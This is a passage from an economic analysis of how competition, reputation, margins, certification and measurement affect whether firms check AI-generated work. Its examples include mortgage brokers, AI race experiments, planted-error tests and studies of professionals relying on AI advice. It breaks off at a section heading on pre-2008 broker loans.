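These are all models, so it would help to know how people behave in a similar situation. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants online and told them they represented companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They then saw each other's choice. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each in the round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

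The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 units (worth £2), and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

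If players had to pick one option for the whole race, the race would have the same three zones as the brokers' market. When the maximum risk is below 51.5%, the only stable outcome is for both to play Unsafe. Above 92.1%, the only stable outcome is for both to play Safe. In between, both outcomes are stable.

Among the 338 participants analysed, the average rate of Unsafe choices after the first round was 64.0% when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. This might be because both treatments fall in the zone where either outcome can last. But in the researchers' fuller model, where players can also copy their rival's last move, careful play becomes dominant at 90%, and participants showed no such shift. Participants did choose Unsafe more often at 10%, but the researchers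 added that treatment later, with a different mix of nationalities, and the difference is no longer significant after controlling for players' characteristics. The experiment is poor evidence on whether bigger penalties work.

The researchers' unplanned analyses produced the more interesting results. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. That fits the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors, although the association is smaller and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057) in a model that gives each pair its own baseline. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both players had just chosen Safe, but this is significant only if the model includes their first-round choice (p = 0.048 with it, 0.113 without). Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these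 associations as cause and effect.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less careful. The unsafe option also paid more per round even when both players chose it, so someone racing alone for the same payments might have chosen it just as often. A version in which some participants had no rival, or no prize for finishing first, would be much more informative.

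In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models chose Unsafe between 17% (GPT-5-nano) and 83% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) of the time, compared with 56% for people. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10% and 54% of the time when it was 90%, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12% and 15% throughout.

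The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, which is a closer test of what extra rivals do. GPT-5-nano's rate rose from 16% to 27%, then fell to 22%, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. Adding players also changed the payments and the length of the instructions, so even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret.

The models also probably did not understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. In other models, describing the company's executive as liking risk raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points compared with the most cautious description. A firm that lets AI agents decide when to check should probably worry more about their instructions than about how many competitors it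 has.

The race differs from the brokers' market in several ways. One player takes nearly all the money, whereas a slow broker still keeps 30 files. Only a winner can suffer the setback, so a loser isn't penalised for carelessness, but a broker may have to pay for any bad file. The players have no customers to deceive and can hurt only themselves. They also see exactly what their rival did, while a broker sees only that a competitor answers faster, which could mean skipped checks or better software. The experiment's strongest result may not hold in a market where checking is hidden, because it is a reaction to the rival's visible choice. Field evidence on inspectors whose clients choose them is closer to the brokers' situation.

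### When rivalry lowers checking and when it raises it

In the two-broker game, the main question is which broker customers prefer. The table keeps the $300 margin and varies the number of files a broker wins by being the only one to skip checks.

| Files won by a broker who alone skips | Both keep checking if x is at least | Brokers who both skip start checking if x is above |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $50 | $60 |
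| 50 | $100 | $100 |
| 60 | $133 | $140 |
| 70 | $157 | $180 |
| 90 | $189 | $260 |

Competition makes firms check less when customers notice speed but not checks, and checking falls further the more readily customers switch. If a fast answer wins 90 files, firms in a market where checking has stopped will resume it only if the liability share reaches 52%.

In the top row, customers can tell which brokers check and prefer them. The thresholds fall below the cost of the check, so even the broker with the 15% share now checks every file. Lenders can bring this about more easily than borrowers, because they see many files from each broker and can send their business elsewhere.

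A smaller margin also lowers the thresholds, because there is less to gain from an extra file. If each file earns $150 instead of $300, and the fast broker again wins 70, they drop from $157 and $180 to $114 and $120. Price competition that reduces a generous margin can therefore protect checking, as long as the price still covers the cost of the check. Competition is most harmful where commissions are fixed and generous, because brokers then win business mainly through speed.

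Rivalry can also increase checking by making errors worse for whoever makes them. In Tsoy's model, this happens because a firm pays for its accidents and a safer firm can undercut the others. In court, opposing lawyers gain by exposing an invented citation, so somebody is more likely to trace the error. Competing brokers can take each other's customers, but they rarely catch each other's mistakes because they don't have access to each other's files.

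## Testing whether reputation keeps firms checking

The expected penalty in the two-broker game included business that a broker loses later because customers hear about its errors. If that loss were large enough, firms would check without any fines or lawsuits. With the earlier error and tracing rates (5% and 30%), 1.5% of unchecked files lead to an error that is traced to the broker. For reputation alone to make skipping cost an average of $100 a file, each traced error would have to cost the broker $6,667, which is the profit on about 33 future files at $200 each. If a rival can win 70 files by skipping checks, each traced error would have to cost the profit on about 52 files to keep both brokers checking, and on more than 60 to get them to start.

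### Why reputation needs a profit margin

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep sellers honest if no court enforced their promises. They assumed conditions that strongly favor reputation: customers share information for free, and a seller who cheats one of them loses all of them from the next period on. Even so, sellers in their model always cheat at the ordinary competitive price. That price only just covers the cost of good work, so sellers give up no profit when they lose future sales. Customers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality.

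Good work therefore needs a price above its cost, and the future profit has to outweigh the one-time saving from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the extra to "protection money". Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large it must be, and later published the argument as *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). Let p be the price, c the cost of good work, c₀ the cost of the worst work a seller can pass off as good, and r the interest rate over the time between one sale and the next. A seller who cheats once and then leaves the market earns p − c₀. An honest seller earns p − c now and in every later period, which is worth (p − c)(1 + r)/r today. Honesty pays if

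p ≥ c + r(c − c₀)

For the broker, c − c₀ is the $100 cost of checking a file. If the customer comes back every year and always finds out about a skipped check, and the interest rate is 5%, a premium of $5 a file is enough to keep the broker checking.

A margin above cost attracts new firms, and Klein and Leffler expect them to compete it away through spending that loses its value if customers leave, such as advertising or expensive shop fittings. This spending doesn't weaken the incentive to be honest, because a firm that cheats can't get the money back. A lawyer's years of training may work the same way. The margin won't keep a firm honest if everyone knows when it will make its last sale. The firm will cheat on that sale, so customers won't pay a premium for it. That removes the reason to be honest on the sale before, and so on back to the first.

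### Whether a low price warns customers

In Klein and Leffler's model, customers refuse any price below the level that keeps sellers honest, because they can work out that a seller charging so little has too little to lose by cheating. Nobody would buy an audit priced below that level. If real customers behaved this way, price competition could not remove the margin that keeps firms honest.

Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, found a gap in this argument. A broker saves $100 by skipping a check whether the fee is high or low. The broker is deterred by the risk of losing profit on later files, which depends on later fees. Suppose a broker offers a new lender one month at a discount and then returns to the usual fee. If the lender stays, the broker has more future business to protect, so the promise to check is believable and a rational lender accepts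 the offer. But every other broker can make the same offer, and this competition removes the profit that gave them all a reason to check. Kranton shows that there may then be no stable outcome in which firms do good work. The problem doesn't arise if customers won by a discount soon leave, because the broker would then gain more by skipping their checks, and lenders who knew this would refuse the discount.

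A low price is a warning only if customers expect it to last. Kranton's formula also multiplies Shapiro's premium by the ratio of a firm's workload in its busiest period to its average workload. A broker with twice the usual number of files, which might happen when interest rates fall and people refinance, needs twice the margin to resist skipping checks.

In laboratory markets, buyers were less alert to quality than either theory assumes. Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods*, let sellers build reputations under monopoly, fixed prices and price competition. Having several sellers helped buyers whether or not prices were fixed, but price competition made the market less efficient because buyers paid too little attention to reputation. When prices were fixed too low, buyers also paid less attention to quality, and sellers provided less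 of it. Buyers in the experiment could judge quality after the purchase, which most borrowers and investors cannot do.

The two-broker game held the expected penalty fixed, and under that assumption thin margins appeared to help keep brokers checking. A penalty that consists of lost future business, however, shrinks along with the margin. When a file earns $150 before checking instead of $300, each lost file costs the broker only $50, so a traced error has to lose the broker 152 files instead of 52 to keep both brokers checking. Price competition can therefore protect checking where most of the penalty comes from fines and claims, but it weakens checking where firms mainly fear for their reputation.

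Kranton suggests that professional associations can preserve the margin by limiting entry, setting standards and punishing members who fall short. But an association could also limit entry and raise fees without checking the quality of its members' work.

### A model of AI services with hidden checking

Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, apply the reputation argument to AI output. In their model, competing firms buy answers from an AI model, check them and sell them on. Customers see the price and which AI model the firm uses, but not how much effort e the firm puts into checking. The chance that an answer contains an error is

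h(e) = h₀ × exp(−βe)

where h₀ is the AI model's own error rate and β measures how effective checking is. Each extra unit of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining errors, but costs more than the unit before. A customer who gets a wrong answer notices it and leaves for good.

A firm that skips checking saves c(e), the cost of the effort, but raises its chance of losing the customer from h(e) to h₀. It prefers checking to skipping if

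c(e) ≤ δ × [h₀ − h(e)] × V

Here δ is the discount factor, meaning what a dollar of profit in the next period is worth today, and V is the value of a continuing customer:

V = (p − k − c(e)) ÷ (1 − δ(1 − h(e)))

The top line is the profit per period, where k is the fee for the AI model. The bottom line allows for the wait and for the chance that the customer leaves. Competition pushes the price down until checking is only just worthwhile, which gives a minimum price of

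p = k + c(e) × [1 + (1 − δ(1 − h(e))) ÷ (δ(h₀ − h(e)))]

In the paper's numerical example, the cheaper AI model has an error rate of 20% and a fee of 0.05, β is 0.7, and effort e costs e²/8. One unit of effort cuts the error rate to 9.9% and brings the total cost to 0.175. The minimum price that keeps a firm checking is about 0.36 if δ, the weight the firm puts on future business, is 0.95, and about 0.71 if δ is 0.75. Customers must therefore pay more above cost when a firm cares less about future business. In one-off dealings δ is zero, so no price makes checking worthwhile and firms compete only on their fees and AI models.

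These minimum prices are too low, however. The condition compares full effort with none, but a firm can also check a little less. At a price of 0.36, the firm does best by cutting its effort to about 0.55, and the error rate rises to 13.6%. The broker who took only a quick look at each file gave in to the same temptation. For one unit of effort to be the firm's best choice, the saving from slightly less checking must not exceed the expected loss of business:

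c′(e) ≤ δ × βh(e) × V

That raises the minimum price from 0.36 to 0.72 when δ is 0.95, and from 0.71 to 1.73 when δ is 0.75.

Iyidogan and Ozkes also prove that firms check more when more of their customers have a lot to lose. In the example, low-stakes customers gain 1 from a correct answer and lose 1.5 from a wrong one, while high-stakes customers gain 3 and lose 10. Firms compete to offer the contract that is best for the average customer, so a larger share of high-stakes customers leads to more checking at a higher price. This result still holds under the stricter condition, because the extra margin doesn't depend on the mix of customers. Once high-stakes customers make up about a quarter of the market, firms in the example switch to a more expensive AI model with a 13% error rate.

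Iyidogan and Ozkes infer that fields such as law and medicine will get more checking without intervention. But many errors remain even in the example. The paper gives an error rate below 2% once effort levels off at 1.97, but its formula gives 5.0% for the cheaper AI model and 3.3% for the more expensive one. The result also requires that the people with a lot to lose choose the firm, which is true of a client hiring a lawyer but not of an investor reading an audit opinion.

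### Customers who never find out

The model's most important assumption is that customers notice every error at once. Suppose they notice only 5% of errors and otherwise carry on as before. The table gives the price needed to sustain one unit of effort with the cheaper AI model.

| | All errors noticed, δ = 0.95 | All errors noticed, δ = 0.75 | 5% of errors noticed, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price at which full effort beats none | 0.36 | 0.71 | 1.61 |
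| Price at which full effort also beats checking less | 0.72 | 1.73 | 4.32 |

At that level of effort, the service is worth at most 0.75 to a low-stakes customer and 1.71 to a high-stakes one. If customers notice only one error in twenty, it takes a price of 4.32 to keep the firm checking that carefully, and neither customer would pay that much.

Mortgage borrowers are close to this case. Shapiro's premium grows when customers buy rarely or miss bad work. If a customer detects a fraction d of skipped checks, the premium becomes r(c − c₀)/d. Suppose a borrower returns every seven years and, generously, traces errors as well as a lender does, so that d is 1.5%. At 5% interest a year, the broker would need a margin of about $2,700 a file for that borrower's future business to justify checking, compared with $200 in the example. A lender who receives a file from the broker every week gives the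 broker a much stronger reason to check. The broker then needs a margin of only about $6, or about $11 if errors take a year to surface and the broker can skip checks in the meantime.

This assumes that the lender drops a broker after one traced error. Since real checks miss some errors, that policy would also punish careful brokers. A lender who waits for more errors would have little evidence to judge by, because a broker who skips every check has a 46% chance of getting through a year of weekly files without a traced error. Lenders could learn faster by pooling their records, since the effect on reputation depends on how soon the broker deals with anyone who has heard about the error.

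Reviews might do the same for borrowers. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* cites a field experiment in which online ratings improved the service customers received from experts, but letting customers diagnose the problem themselves did not. However, a borrower who writes a review the week after closing can rate the broker's speed and manners but will rarely know whether the income figure was right.

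Reputation protects litigants better, at least against invented citations. Many people hire a lawyer only once, but if an opponent exposes the citation and a judge issues an order naming the lawyer, the next client can find that order in the public record. Reputation can work among one-time customers if each can learn what happened to the last. It will do much less about relevant cases that the AI tool missed, since the opponent has no reason to point them out.

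Investors don't hire the auditor, but they could demand a higher return from companies whose auditors have a poor record, which would give those companies a reason to hire a careful auditor. Restatements are so rare, though, that investors have few failures to judge by. The company is the auditor's repeat customer, and a company that dislikes awkward questions may reward an auditor for asking fewer.

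Even when customers learn how good a firm's work is, they learn late. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) shows that this delay alone makes reputation work imperfectly, because firms must wait to be rewarded for good work.

### When buyers stop inspecting

A lender could inspect files instead of waiting for errors to surface. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, models what happens if buyers give this up. The paper is about work that draws on years of human learning, but the logic extends to checked and unchecked files. Buyers inspect if

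g × Δq ≥ c_v

where g, from 0 to 1, is how reliably an inspection tells good work from bad, Δq is the difference in value between them, and c_v is the cost of inspecting. If a checked file is worth $500 more to a lender than an unchecked one, and an inspection has a reliability of 0.5, the lender should be willing to pay up to $250 for it. If polished AI output reduces the reliability to 0.1, an inspection is worth only $50, and the lender stops.

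Without inspections, everyone gets the same price, based on the average quality of the work. If a checked file is worth $1,000, an unchecked one is worth $500, and 60% of brokers check, a lender who can't tell which files were checked will pay $800 for each. Careful brokers leave once this price no longer covers their costs. Their departure lowers the average quality and the price, which drives out more of them.

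When careful brokers leave the market depends on what careful work costs. If a checked file costs $600 to produce, they can stay in business until fewer than 20% of brokers check. If it costs $850, they start to leave when the share falls below 70%. The model therefore fits expensive expertise better than a $100 check. It also assumes that firms can't start or stop checking. A careful broker who gets the same $800 as everyone else could stop checking and keep the extra $100, which seems more likely than closing the business.

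Cao has some evidence for the first step. At least 50 of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, contained fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. Reviewers could have looked up the references, but evidently many did not. The example doesn't show careful authors leaving the field. Cao also asserts that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because courts punish those who don't, but cites only a sanctions ruling and a judge's standing order. These are evidence of what courts do and don't show how many lawyers check.

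### When certificates and disclosure help

If a careful firm could prove for free that it checks, reputation would matter much less. Careful firms would supply the proof, and customers would assume the worst of any firm that stayed silent. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, examine why this may fail even when certificates are truthful. In their model, two firms choose between a reliable service and a faster, cheaper one, and then compete on price. Only a fraction λ of customers understand a certificate. If v is the benefit of reliability to a customer, ℓ what the delay costs that customer and c the extra cost of reliable work, then, leaving aside fixed costs and the price of the certificate, a firm gains from being the only reliable one if

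λv > ℓ + c

Suppose the customer bears all the harm from errors, so that v is $500, and the delay costs $30 and the check $100. Firms then check only if more than 26% of customers understand the certificate. If only 20% do, neither firm checks, although checking would make society $370 better off per file. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. They assume, a little oddly, that firms stop certifying when both are reliable, but the trap doesn't depend on that assumption.

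Certificates can't make customers pay for other people's safety. If the customer bears only 15% of the harm, v falls to $75, less than the $130 that checking costs in money and delay, so the certificate fails even if everyone understands it.

Simple information can help customers who do have something at stake. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, gave people tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, participants could do the task themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Without information about the systems, people learned little from experience. They used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when many were bad. An accuracy score improved people's choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, although it helped less when bad systems dominated. Another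 group also saw the quality of each system's data, so they knew which systems were good. They avoided the bad ones but handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned around 20% less than they could have.

The researchers guaranteed that the scores were accurate, which no broker's website does. As evidence from outside the laboratory, Erlei and colleagues cite prominent restaurant hygiene grades, which improved practices, and public report cards in health care, which influenced patients' choices but gave providers a reason to select patients by risk. A published error rate could similarly lead brokers to turn away self-employed borrowers with complicated incomes, since that is the easiest way to improve the rate.

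Disclosure is more useful if it describes something the firm can't stop doing unnoticed. In one of the experiments in *From Digital Distrust*, human experts could delegate to a language model and choose the goal it pursued. When customers could see that goal, experts whose models put the customers' interests alongside their own won business from experts whose models were selfish, and the market became much more efficient. These gains disappeared when the goal was hidden. A broker could similarly disclose that its software won't release a file until a bank has confirmed the applicant's income.

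Someone still has to check that the rule is switched on. Cao argues that disclosure becomes informative only when audits, liability, purchasing rules or platform requirements back it up, because firms that benefit from looking like everyone else won't volunteer the truth. A lender can provide that backing by requiring a record of the bank's confirmation with every file and calling the bank about a few of them, whereas a borrower shown the same record would have to take it on trust.

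## Measuring whether AI work is really being checked

Regulators and insurers rarely have evidence as direct as a lender's call to the bank. They mostly see errors that have come to light, and the number of these errors depends on much more than how carefully firms check.

### Errors made, errors caught and checks performed

It helps to keep four quantities apart:

- Errors made are the errors in AI output before anyone checks it.
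- Errors caught inside the firm are those its own staff find before the work goes out.
- Errors caught by outsiders are those that lenders, opposing lawyers or inspectors find afterwards.
- Checks performed are the files that somebody actually checked, whether or not they contained an error.

The table follows a group of brokers over three years, with invented numbers and checks that catch every error.

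| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files prepared with AI | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Errors made | 50 (5%) | 200 (5%) | 40 (1%) |
| Share of files checked | 60% | 80% | 25% |
| Errors caught inside the firm | 30 | 160 | 10 |
| Share of remaining errors that outsiders catch | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Errors caught by outsiders | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| Errors nobody finds | 14 | 16 | 12 |

Between the first and second years, the number of errors caught by outsiders quadruples, even though brokers check more of their files and the share of files that go out with an error halves, from 2% to 1%. The number caught rises because brokers use AI four times as much and lenders look harder for errors. In the third year, brokers get a better tool and largely stop checking, yet the number caught falls. Even then, they aren't necessarily checking too little, because at an error rate of 1%, a $100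 check prevents only $100 of harm on average.

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, mentions a public database of more than 2,293 AI hallucination incidents, all of them errors that somebody caught. Williams also cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share flagged by an AI-text detector rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. If the use of AI in court filings grew that fast, the number of incidents could have risen steeply even if no lawyer had become less careful.

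### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues proposed planting errors to reward careful reviewers, but the same method can measure how carefully reviewers check. The firm inserts known errors into some AI drafts, sends them out for review with the normal work, counts how many errors the reviewers catch, and removes any they missed before the work goes out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that a reviewer who misses an error could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

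The firm also has to count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 loan files contained errors, a reviewer would catch 22 of them and stop 95 sound files.

The result depends heavily on which errors the firm plants. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of errors when the planted rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.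 An experienced lawyer may notice that a leading case is missing, so Williams overstates the problem a little in arguing that reading the output can't reveal an omission even in principle. But a firm that plants only wrong figures will probably overrate its reviewers.

A firm that reports its own catch rate has a reason to plant easy errors, so a lender or regulator who relies on the rate should supply the errors. Staff may also warn each other about the test files. Small tests are imprecise too. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%.

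### Re-checks of a random sample

A re-check is a second, independent check of a sample of finished work, used to test the first. Researchers used re-checks to test pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. A re-check relies on real errors, so nobody has to guess which ones to plant. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recommends re-checking work done with and without AI, and doing it blind, so that the second reviewer doesn't know which is which. The difference in errors found is the number of extra errors that get through when AI is used.

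Establishing that an error rate is low takes many re-checks. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of files contain an error, a lender needs to re-check 299 randomly chosen files and find no errors. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 0.85%, and establishing that the rate is below that level takes 352 error-free files.

Re-checking finished files shows how many errors got through but not how many the first reviewer caught. The second reviewer needs the AI's original drafts to estimate that. Suppose the first reviewer found 40 errors in a set of drafts and the second found 30, including 24 that the first had also found. The first reviewer's estimated catch rate is 80% (24 ÷ 30), so the drafts probably contained about 50 errors (40 ÷ 0.8). This estimate assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. If both tend to overlook omissions, as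 Litvak's AI reviewers did, the first reviewer's true catch rate is lower.

A firm can spoil a re-check by choosing the files itself or tidying them up beforehand. It can also show the second reviewer the first reviewer's notes, which makes agreement more likely. Reviewers also need to verify the sources for some of the sampled files to catch forgeries.

### Review time and the share of suggestions changed

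Planted errors and re-checks cost money, but software records review times and edits automatically. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the work gets more complex.

A reviewer who spends less time on each file may be careless, or may be responding sensibly to a better tool. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed requests for default judgment with an AI assistant worked 24% to 34% faster and were more accurate. Checking time should also fall when the AI output improves. Lijo models checking as a search in which a reviewer needs, for example, five minutes on average to find an error that is there. In that case, if the tool's error rate falls to a tenth and checking is still worthwhile, the best checking time falls by 11.5 minutes.

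Review time is easy to fake, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. A record of whether the reviewer opened the bank statement is more informative, although a reviewer can still open it without reading it.

The share of AI suggestions that reviewers change is even harder to interpret. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, a perfect reviewer changes 5% of its suggestions, so a good tool should produce a low share. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians changed only about 8% of the text of AI-drafted reports but still verified all of it. The share also depends on how much work a correction takes. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

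An edit also does not prove that the reviewer found the error. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. The medical reference service Epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to address the errors adequately. If both ranges apply to each faulty draft, at least four physicians per draft edited the message without adequately addressing the error, and a firm that counted edits would have credited them with checking it.

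Any of these measures will become less reliable once people's pay depends on it. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable when it becomes a target, and warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. A reviewer who needs to change 5% of suggestions can reword a few sentences to reach that figure. Review time and edit rates are probably most useful for deciding which reviewers' files to re-check.

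### Studies of people at work

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the best-known experiment on how professionals use AI advice, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua could mark every decision. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or a tool that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their tool was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accurate decisions.

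Recruiters whose tool was 75% accurate spent about 30 seconds on each application and followed the tool's advice 53% of the time. Those whose tool was 85% accurate spent about 19 seconds and followed it 74% of the time. This is good evidence that people put less work into each file when they have a more accurate tool.

The evidence that it made their decisions worse is much weaker. Recruiters were right 75.4% of the time with the weaker tool and 74.4% with the better one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06) only on a ten-point scale that also counts how confident they were. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed the better tool. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, and notes that the two tools'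 descriptions differed in wording as well as accuracy, so the cause of the change in effort is unclear.

Recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time, so those with the 85%-accurate tool mostly lost accuracy by overruling it too often, which is hard to describe as over-trust. Dell'Acqua also doesn't report how often recruiters overruled the tool when it was wrong, which is the most important number for measuring checking. No recruiter stood to lose clients to a faster one, so the experiment can't show how competition affects checking.

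Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals between September and December 2025 for *Resume-ing Control*, and competition did come up. Recruiters described an arms race in which applicants use AI to send more and better-looking applications, and recruiters use AI to filter them. Some also mentioned colleagues who closed cases faster, and one feared that avoiding AI would make the company "less competitive".

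The arms race is between recruiters and applicants, though, and pressure from colleagues and other companies was a reason to adopt AI rather than to skip checks. Recruiters explained their lack of checking in terms of trust. One saw no need to double-check the applicants a tool had filtered out, and another moved the 15% of applicants that an AI agent had approved to an interview "almost blindly". The arms race made some recruiters more careful, because a CV that matched the job perfectly now looked suspicious. The researchers chose people who used generative AI in hiring and relied on their accounts of their own work, so the interviews are more useful for suggesting explanations than for testing them.

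Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026), in *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, studied a 28-hour programming contest with 90 participants and interviewed four of them. All four said they tried to check AI output before using it. One student normally asked for small pieces of code that were easy to review, but accepted bigger ones during the contest because time was short. A software engineer often couldn't judge the AI's data-science work for lack of mathematical background, which a later deadline would not have fixed. The study didn't measure how much participants checked. The interviews suggest that time pressure reduces checking, but they don't show whether competing against other teams made any difference, because every team had the same deadline.

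More recent experiments with professionals mostly concern over-trust. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate, serious errors in three of the cases. Physicians who also saw the model's general accuracy and a reliability rating for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Better information improved their work without any change in pay or competition, which suggests that the other physicians trusted the advice too much. But the ratings, which came from three other AI models, also made checking easier by showing physicians where to look.

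Lijo isolates over-trust more cleanly, though with an AI reviewer instead of a person. The reviewer checked figures in short briefs against company filings. When Lijo told it that errors in the drafts were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

It can also be hard to tell whether people fail to check AI output because they trust it too much or because little is at stake. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment in which consultants used AI on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Lijo says they worked faster than consultants without AI and were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model too much, or seen little reason to check an exercise with no real client. Lijo suggests varying the stakes or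 telling participants the error rate to find out which.

None of these studies compared people who faced more competition with people who faced less, so none of them isolates its effect on checking.

### A comparison that would isolate competition

To measure that effect, researchers would need similar firms that use the same tools but face different amounts of competition. Suppose brokers in several towns use the same AI tool, deal with the same lender, and earn the same commission, and then a new broker opens in some of the towns. The lender's records show how often the existing brokers confirmed incomes with a bank before and after the new broker opened.

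| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns with a new rival | 80% | 60% | −20 points |
| Towns without one | 80% | 72% | −8 points |

The eight-point fall in the towns without a new rival must have another cause, such as growing trust in the tool. If that cause affected all the towns equally, competition accounts for the remaining 12 points. But new brokers tend to open where business is growing, and busy brokers may skip checks. The comparison therefore requires towns with similar growth in applications as well as similar brokers.

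An experiment would avoid this problem. A website that passes borrowers' enquiries to brokers could randomly divide the brokers into two groups and send both groups the same number of enquiries. The first broker to answer would get the customer in one group, while brokers in the other would take turns. If the first group checked less, the cause would be competition on speed. Telling half the brokers in each group the tool's true error rate would show how much over-trust in the tool further reduces checking.

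Such a study should count checks performed as well as errors. It would need about 290 files in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in checking from 80% to 70% of files. It would need about 2,300 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share of files that go out with an error. Both numbers would be higher if each broker supplied many files, because one broker's files tend to be alike.

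The researchers would also need the tool's error rate to know whether the lost checks mattered. With the earlier figures, a fall of 12 points leaves society $4,800 worse off per 100 files if the tool is wrong 5% of the time, and no worse off if it is wrong 1% of the time.

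## Mortgage broking: income checks, speed and altered documents

Mortgage lenders keep a record of every loan and eventually learn whether the borrower repaid it, so mortgage lending has better evidence than most other trades on what happens when nobody checks an income. Almost all of that evidence is older than today's AI tools.

### Who checks a borrower's income, and when errors surface

A broker collects a borrower's documents, works out the income and sends the application to a lender. According to *Liar's Loan?* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014), US brokers typically approach several banks and work on commission, and their pay depends mainly on the volume of loans they originate, not on whether the loans perform. A broker who stops an application over a doubtful payslip usually earns nothing from it, and the borrower can take the same payslip to another broker.

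The lender's underwriter then compares the application with the bank statements and with the rules of whoever will buy the loan. Toles and colleagues call this difficult and tedious because bank statements follow no standard format. The underwriter can catch a broker's arithmetic mistakes this way, but exposing an altered statement may take a call to the employer or the bank. A broker who doesn't want to wait for that call can send the next file to a lender that doesn't make it. Lenders therefore compete for brokers, who are themselves competing for borrowers, and either kind of competition could discourage checking.

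After a loan closes, nobody has much reason to recheck the borrower's income while the repayments arrive. Jiang and colleagues found that loans made after a rapid rise in state house prices were more likely to go bad eventually, but less likely to in the first year. They think this is because prices tended to keep rising for a while. A borrower who can't afford the repayments can usually sell or refinance as long as the house is worth more than the loan. Loans with low introductory payments also went bad unusually often, but only after the first 12 months. A false income figure can therefore stay hidden for much of a housing boom.

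### Broker loans and exaggerated incomes before 2008

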